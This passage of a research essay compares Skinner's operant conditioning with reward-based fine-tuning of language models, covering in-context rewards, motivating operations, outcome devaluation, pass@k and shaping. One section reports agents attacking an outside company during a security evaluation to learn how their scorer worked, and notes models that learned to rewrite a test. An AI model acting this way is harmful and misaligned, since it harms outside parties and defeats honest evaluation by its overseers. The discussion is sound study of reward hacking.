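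They then gave six models the same five earlier attempts at each problem and changed only the scores. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than it had without earlier attempts. In another 133, it improved but did at least as well with random or reversed scores as with true ones. In the remaining 14, or just 3.9%, the model improved and did better with true scores than with either random or reversed ones.

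The 3.9% figure probably understates the effect of reward. If the type of score made no difference and there were no ties, true scores would still do better than both alternatives in at least a third of the 147 improved cases. The actual share was under 10%, which suggests many ties, for instance because a model solved the problem under every condition. Such cases don't show whether the model would have used the scores on a harder problem.

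Another experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated an earlier program. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts in the context, sampled 500 new ones per condition, and counted how often the new programs' structure exactly matched that of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attempts.

| What the model saw | Repeated the worst attempt | Repeated the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
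| Earlier attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Earlier attempts with a reversed score | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Seeing the worst attempt made the model repeat it more than four times as often. Pressing a lever without getting food doesn't make a rat press it more often. As expected, true scores made the worst attempt less common and the best one more common. Kwon and colleagues call this effect weak, estimating from the probabilities of the programs that it is about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt at all. In the table, however, adding the true score to the best attempt raised repetition by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for showing the attempt without a score.

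The two studies disagree about whether removing the rewards matters, and they used different models and tasks. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why rewards might work in context. It shows that a network with particular weights can learn from displayed scores by giving higher-scoring earlier examples more influence, but it does not show that ordinary training produces those weights. For the models that Kwon and colleagues tested, imitation of earlier attempts explains more of the improvement than reinforcement does.

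### Counterparts of hunger

Michael's definition of a discriminative stimulus assumes that the reinforcer is currently effective, as food is for a hungry rat. He used the term *establishing operation* for a change, such as food deprivation, that makes an event more effective as a reinforcer and immediately increases the frequency of behavior that has led to that event. Behavior analysts now use *motivating operation* for changes that either increase or decrease a reinforcer's effectiveness.

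None of the behavior analysts cited here applies this idea to fine-tuning, but GRPO has something like the first effect. If only one of the eight completions in a group is correct, its score of 1 becomes an advantage of about 2.65. If seven are correct, each of them gets an advantage of only about 0.38, so the same score has one-seventh of the effect per completion. This resembles the way pellets lose value as a rat eats more of them. The learning rate changes the effect of a score more generally, because it scales every update.

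Neither the learning rate nor the group's scores have Michael's second effect, an immediate change in how often the behavior occurs. When a rat that has learned to press a lever for food gets hungry, it presses more before it gets any more food. If a developer doubles the learning rate, the model's answers stay the same until the next update. The group's scores can't affect the completions in that group either, because the software calculates the scores after the model has generated the completions.

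Edwards, Lotfizadeh and Poling, in *Motivating Operations and Stimulus Control*, propose a revision that might seem to help. They argue that hunger strengthens the control that relevant discriminative stimuli already have, rather than directly producing every response that has ever led to food. In one experiment they cite, rats earned food by pressing one lever after a morphine injection and another after saline. When later given a quarter of the training dose, none pressed the morphine lever, whether or not they had eaten beforehand. Similarly, a thirsty person asks for water when a waiter is present, and says "agua" if the waiter speaks Spanish.

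A prompt could change an agent's behavior immediately, as hunger does. Suppose an agent that runs a shop offers more discounts when the prompt states that the shop is short of cash. If the checker gave more reward for discounts when cash was short, the statement is simply a discriminative stimulus. If the checker gave the same reward whether or not cash was short, the agent's reaction probably comes from what it learned before reward training. The statement doesn't make a score of 1 more effective in changing the weights in either case.

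A motivating operation is more plausible within a single context, where the agent can read the results of its actions. A researcher could test whether news of a successful sale makes the agent repeat the sales method more often when cash is short than when it is plentiful. The experiments by Kwon and colleagues give some reason to expect a small effect, since even clearly labelled scores changed repetition by only about a point.

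### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have a more direct test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. In an experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981), rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received another type without pressing. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after the rats ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food. Rats that had become averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

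No press produced food in the last stage, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less from new consequences. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Later work found that rats trained for much longer may keep pressing anyway, which psychologists call a habit. Edwards and colleagues group these "revaluation" procedures with motivating operations because both change the value of a reinforcer.

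We can predict the result of devaluing a numerical reward without running the experiment. Suppose reward training has taught a model to answer 42, and the developer then changes the checker so that 42 scores 0. Until the next update, the model will answer as before, because its weights and prompt have not changed. In this respect, any behavior that policy-gradient training strengthens is a habit with regard to the score.

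The result is less certain if the model can read the outcome during training. Suppose an agent has two tools, one that returns red tokens and one that returns blue tokens, and the checker rewards both colors equally. Each training prompt offers only one tool, so the agent learns to use both. The researcher then freezes the weights and adds a statement that red tokens are now worthless. The test prompts offer both tools, don't mention which tool returns which color, and give no results.

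If the agent now uses the red-token tool in 10% of trials instead of 50%, its choice depends on the outcome's current value. If it stays at 50%, training has strengthened tool use without making it depend on what the tools return. A second copy of the model, trained with the colors swapped, would show whether the tools' names explain the result. The researcher should also test a copy that has never used the tools, because the statement about red tokens might affect the choice for some other reason.

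The rats learned the food's new value by becoming ill, whereas the agent would learn about the tokens from a sentence. That might not be enough, since the most rigid models in the rock-paper-scissors study kept following a stated rule after the odds had reversed. Even a clear positive result would apply only to the tokens, which the agent can read, and not to the score that changed its weights.

### Models that reason about their graders

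A model can take account of a grader without receiving its scores. It may infer from a prompt, a test file or its earlier training that its work will be graded. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of an incident in which agents attacked an outside company while undergoing a security evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked rather than by stealing the answers.

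This finding makes it hard to argue that graders play no part in what models do. But it doesn't contradict Ringer's point, because an agent can investigate a scorer without the score ever entering the network. It also doesn't show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake. They may have studied the scorer to find out what the task required. They might also have been repeating a method that earned reward in earlier training, much as the models in *Countdown-Code* learned to rewrite a test.

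Turner applied his argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining matters because a language model has already read about rewards, tests and graders before its first reward-based update, whereas the agent in his trash example starts with no computations about reward to strengthen. If the model reasons about the grader in a completion that then scores well, the update can make such reasoning more common. Turner has since accepted this point, although he still doubts that ordinary training will produce agents that mainly pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to his essay, notes that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

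Turner's definition suggests a test that the incident didn't provide. A researcher could repeatedly offer an agent a choice between completing a task that nobody will score and getting a high score without completing the task. An agent that reliably chose the score, across many kinds of task and without being told to, would be a reward optimizer in his sense.

Skinner would not have needed that result to call the agent's behavior operant, and he could have explained the behavior without appealing to future goals. In *A brief survey of operant behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), he writes that people take advice only when taking other advice from similar sources has already had reinforcing consequences, not because of the particular consequence that will follow. By the same reasoning, an agent might act on a description of a grader because acting on such descriptions earned reward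 during training. To test this explanation, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with prompts that describe the grader accurately to one copy and misleadingly to the other, and then compare how much each copy relies on the description of a new grader.

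## Whether reward selects existing completions or shapes new ones

Reward can strengthen a completion only after the model has produced it. If reward does nothing more, a trained model gives only answers that its base model could already give, some of them more often. Skinner claimed that reinforcement in operant conditioning can also build responses the animal has never made. The comparison between operant conditioning and fine-tuning is stronger if reward can likewise build new completions.

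### Operant level and shaping

The *operant level* of a response is how often it occurs before any reinforcement. Most rats press a lever now and then without being fed for it, so an experimenter can wait for a press and reinforce it. But Skinner noted in 1937 that an occasional rat never presses during long observation. With such a rat, the experimenter first gives food for approaching the lever, then for lifting the nose towards it, then for raising the front of the body, then for touching the lever, and finally for pressing it. Once the rat reliably performs one step, the experimenter stops giving food for that step and starts giving it for the next. This procedure is called *shaping*, or reinforcement of successive approximations.

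Shaping can also push one property of a response far outside its usual range. Skinner wrote that an experimenter can train a rat to press a lever with a force of 100 grams, although spontaneous presses seldom exceed 20 grams, or to hold it down for 30 seconds instead of the usual two or less.

Some invented figures show how this is possible. Suppose a rat's presses average 12 grams with a standard deviation of 4. A press of 100 grams is 22 standard deviations above the average, so the experimenter would almost certainly never see one. But about 16% of presses are at least one standard deviation above the average. If the experimenter feeds the rat only for those, and raises the requirement each time the average has risen by 4 grams, the average reaches 100 grams after 22 rounds. At every stage, food follows only presses that the rat already makes fairly often. The method works only if reinforcement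 strengthens more than the exact response it follows and the rat keeps varying its presses.

A completion's operant level, its probability before reward training, is never exactly zero, so no completion is strictly new. At most, a completion can be so improbable that it doesn't appear in any sample of practical size.

### Answers that share a consequence

Whether a rat presses a lever with its left paw, its right paw or its nose, the press closes the same switch and brings the same food, so all three belong to one operant. A checker also groups responses by their consequence, for example by returning 1 for both "42" and "The answer is 42". If reward acts on such groups, rewarding one correct answer should make other correct answers more probable, including those not yet sampled.

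Whether this happens depends on the weights. Suppose a model can give four answers to 17 + 25, each with a probability of 25%. The software samples "42" and "32", which get advantages of 1 and −1. It then takes a step of size 1 on the average of the two gradients. The table compares a model that has a separate score for each answer with a model that has one set of scores for the number and another for the wording.

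| Answer | Sampled | Before | After, separate scores | After, shared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | Yes | 25% | 39% | 37% |
| "32" | Yes | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| "The answer is 42" | No | 25% | 23.5% | 37% |
| "The answer is 32" | No | 25% | 23.5% | 13% |

With separate scores, the unsampled correct answer loses as much probability as the unsampled wrong one. With shared scores, it gains as much as the rewarded answer, because the two sampled answers differed only in the number. But if the software had sampled "42" and "The answer is 32", the update would have favored the short wording as well as the right number, and "The answer is 42" would have fallen to 20%. Shared weights therefore can raise the probability of unsampled answers in the checker's class, but don't always do so.

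### How pass@k compares a model with its base

Researchers test whether a model's correct answers are new with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If each sample succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), pass@1 is 1%, pass@64 is 47% and pass@256 is 92%. Averaged over a test, pass@k is the share of problems the model is expected to solve with k attempts at each.

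Reward training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a base model succeeds 10% of the time on one problem and 1% of the time on another, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

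With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems the models solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one sample contained valid reasoning. They also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model. The responses resembled those the base model was most likely to produce, but they measured this on only two problems.

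Later, smaller comparisons had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reward training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reward training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Both pass@64 percentages would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case the drop is a single problem.

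This is good evidence that ordinary reward training mostly selects among existing answers. It does little to undermine the analogy with operant conditioning, because the training described by Yue and colleagues included nothing like shaping. Throughout training, the mathematics models earned reward only for correct final answers. Similarly, an experimenter who withheld food until a rat pressed with 100 grams of force wouldn't have got any heavy presses.

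### Longer training and tasks with many turns

ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, was an early reply to this view. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), it extended training to thousands of steps and performance kept improving. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, such as two-dimensional letter puzzles. They also note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a new ability arose.

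Several results from 2026 show trained models staying ahead at large k. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. At k = 256, the reward-trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. However, the gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6, so some of those 33 solutions may have been rare in the starting model rather than absent. The starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning, so it wasn't a base model.

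On tasks that take many turns, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts (k) grew, under three training algorithms and with several models. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent's best result in two attempts exceeded its base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a small number for testing whether the base model can succeed at all, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all sixteen 72% of the time.

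The training objective may matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps with a modified objective. The trained model solved three 2025 AIME problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved, and the base model assigned low probability to the trained model's responses. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for their two problems, though three problems are hardly stronger evidence than two.

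### Rewards for partial success

None of these comparisons shows whether rewarding approximations can produce an answer that rewarding only the finished answer can't, but the advantage could be large. Suppose a correct solution requires five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently of the others. A complete solution occurs once in 100,000 samples, so about 0.008% of groups of eight samples contain one. If the checker gives credit for the first step alone, 57% of groups contain both a success and a failure, so the model can learn from them. Once training has raised the success rate of every step to 90%, 59% of samples are complete solutions.

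Sun and colleagues tried something very similar with puzzles they based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen any. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on all 128 attempts per problem. Training that rewarded only programs passing every test did not improve the model, because no program earned a reward.

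They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test. Training worked better when they used this partial reward only as a warm-up and then switched to rewarding complete success. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps, but then performance rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

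This is the closest match to Skinner's procedure in the experiments on language models. Partial success earned reward at first and later stopped earning it, like the rat's approach to the lever. Rewarding partial success also seems to have been necessary, since training without it failed. But a model could fail all 128 attempts at a problem and still have a success rate of up to about 2.3% on it, at the 95% confidence level. If the sample included 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, the upper limit on the average success rate is much lower, about 0.023%.

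Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also claim that detailed rewards can teach new behavior. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was correct in 3.9% of samples before training. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has about a 92% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 64 samples (pass@64), so the answer was already in its repertoire. Clay and colleagues also trained a copy to avoid the correct answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. With partial credit, that copy learned to earn more for intermediate results but never gave the correct answer.

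Clay and colleagues also trained models to produce an exact line from a film. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, and rewarding the exact line left its rate at zero. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5%. Rewarding the exact line raised its rate to 10%, and rewarding closeness to the line raised it to nearly 50%. But the closeness reward worked less well than the exact one for a model that already produced the line often. Clay and colleagues suggest that the closeness reward doesn't favor the exact line strongly enough over near misses. Skinner's procedure avoids this problem because earlier approximations stop earning food.

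### Easier problems as approximations

A trainer can also reward success on easier problems and rely on shared weights to carry that success over to harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a diagram in which ten paths of ten points each lead out from a center, and asked for the path to a particular endpoint. The model never succeeded, so reward training had no effect. Two methods meant to reward intermediate steps also failed, because they judge a step by whether it improves the chance of eventual success, and that chance was zero before and after every step. Judging the steps with a more capable model did produce a signal, but the model being trained still failed.

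When half the training problems had only five paths of five points, the model learned to solve the original task. Mixing in problems with two long paths didn't help, because the model learned to check only two branches. Problems with five very short paths didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. All three sets of easier problems earned reward, but only the first strengthened a method that also worked on the original task.

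In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could see where the new solutions came from because they designed all of the model's training. They trained a small network on an artificial grammar in which, for example, "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". They then rewarded the model only for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. In 60% of the reward-training problems, a solution using only the original rules would fit within this limit. In the rest, it would run one or two steps over, so the model needed shortcuts.

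Before reward training, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest test levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned combined steps that pre-training had never included as single steps, such as contracting "bae" directly to "a". These combined steps became more common from about iteration 5,000, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered the original steps.

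The base model did solve a few of the moderately hard problems in 1,024 attempts. Solutions using only ordinary steps would have exceeded the limit, so the model must already have taken occasional shortcuts, whether valid or not. It seems likely that reward selected rare shortcuts, which the model then combined into solutions it had never produced. Skinner's rat came to press heavily in much the same way, since each round of reinforcement selected from presses it already made.

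Comparison with failed attempts helped to select the valid shortcuts. Suppose n of the G completions in a group succeed, and a certain step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Under GRPO, the total push on that step is proportional to

k₊ / n − k₋ / (G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so the shortcut becomes less common. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which strengthened any invalid shortcuts those attempts contained. The model improved faster at first, but then stopped improving and kept taking many invalid steps.

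They report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. After GRPO, the model could produce valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely produced them in 1,024.

### Approximations written by a teacher

Some methods achieve larger gains by supplying part of the solution. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models imitated a teacher's reasoning on 20 problems near the limit of their ability before each of three rounds of GRPO. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B solved 57.8% of 90 AIME problems within 256 attempts before training, 60.0% after plain GRPO and 70.0% with a teacher-guided curriculum.

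Reward alone can't explain these gains, because the teacher supplied text that the model might never have produced. The method combines reinforcement with what Konorski and Miller called putting through. It may also work better than rewarding approximations. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) tested a small model on a number puzzle. Inserting correct intermediate steps into the model's own search attempts, and training it on the results, helped more than rewarding it for reaching those steps.

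### Simulated feedback from caregivers

Whether reward selects or shapes is also a question about verbal behavior, which Skinner himself studied. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, pre-trained small language models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of adult speech to children. They then trained the models with PPO, rewarding the models' own utterances. Each prompt was only the first one or two tokens of an adult's sentence, so the model produced nearly all of the utterance itself.

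No caregiver responded to the models. Instead, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on recorded conversations to predict from a child's utterance how an adult would respond. The four kinds of feedback were:

- **Communicative feedback:** whether the adult acknowledged the utterance or asked for clarification, as with "huh?"
- **Structural alignment:** how far the adult reused the child's sequence of parts of speech
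- **Semantic contingency:** how close the adult's reply was in meaning
- **Affective feedback:** how warm or approving the reply was

The models then generated utterances without an opening phrase, and a classifier judged whether each was grammatical. The table shows the estimated change in the chance of a grammatical utterance, compared with the same models before reward training. The two parts of communicative feedback have separate rows.

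| Feedback behind the reward | Pre-trained on 1 million words | Pre-trained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgments | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Structural alignment may work because adults reuse a child's phrasing more often when it is well formed. But adults also stay close to a child's meaning when they rephrase a mistake, so semantic contingency may do harm by leading the reward model to score mistakes higher.

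None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved the models' preference for a grammatical sentence over a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A reward model trained on labelled sentences from the same tests did improve it, so reward can change such preferences in principle. The caregiver rewards seem to have made well-formed utterances more common without teaching rules that extend to other sentences. That is closer to selection than to shaping, although Liu and colleagues warn that the tests cover only some of the errors that children and models make.

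The effect of reward depended on the amount of pre-training, which fits the idea of an operant level. Models pre-trained on only 100,000 words produced many non-words, and reward affected them erratically. Reward had consistent effects only in models pre-trained on at least 1 million words, which produced more well-formed utterances for it to strengthen.

### An experiment to separate selection from shaping

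Reward has shaped a new response, rather than selected an existing one, if the response is absent from a very large sample of the base model's completions, appears after training that rewards intermediate steps, and doesn't appear after the same amount of training without those rewards. A larger sample supports a stronger claim, because a response that appears in none of n independent completions could still have a rate as high as about 3/n. That is 0.3% for 1,000 completions and 0.003% for 100,000.

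A failed training run can provide a large sample of the base model's completions without extra sampling, because GRPO doesn't change the model while every completion scores 0. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per training step, so 130 steps without a success would provide about 100,000 completions.

The experiment needs at least three copies of the model, all trained on the same prompts without any teacher's text. The first earns reward only for complete success. The second earns reward for approximations at first, then only for complete success. The third is a control that receives the same partial rewards as the second, but shuffled within each group. A fourth could earn reward for approximations to a different program. If the second and fourth copies each produce the program their own approximations led towards, and the first and third never produce either program, the rewarded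 steps must have built the response.
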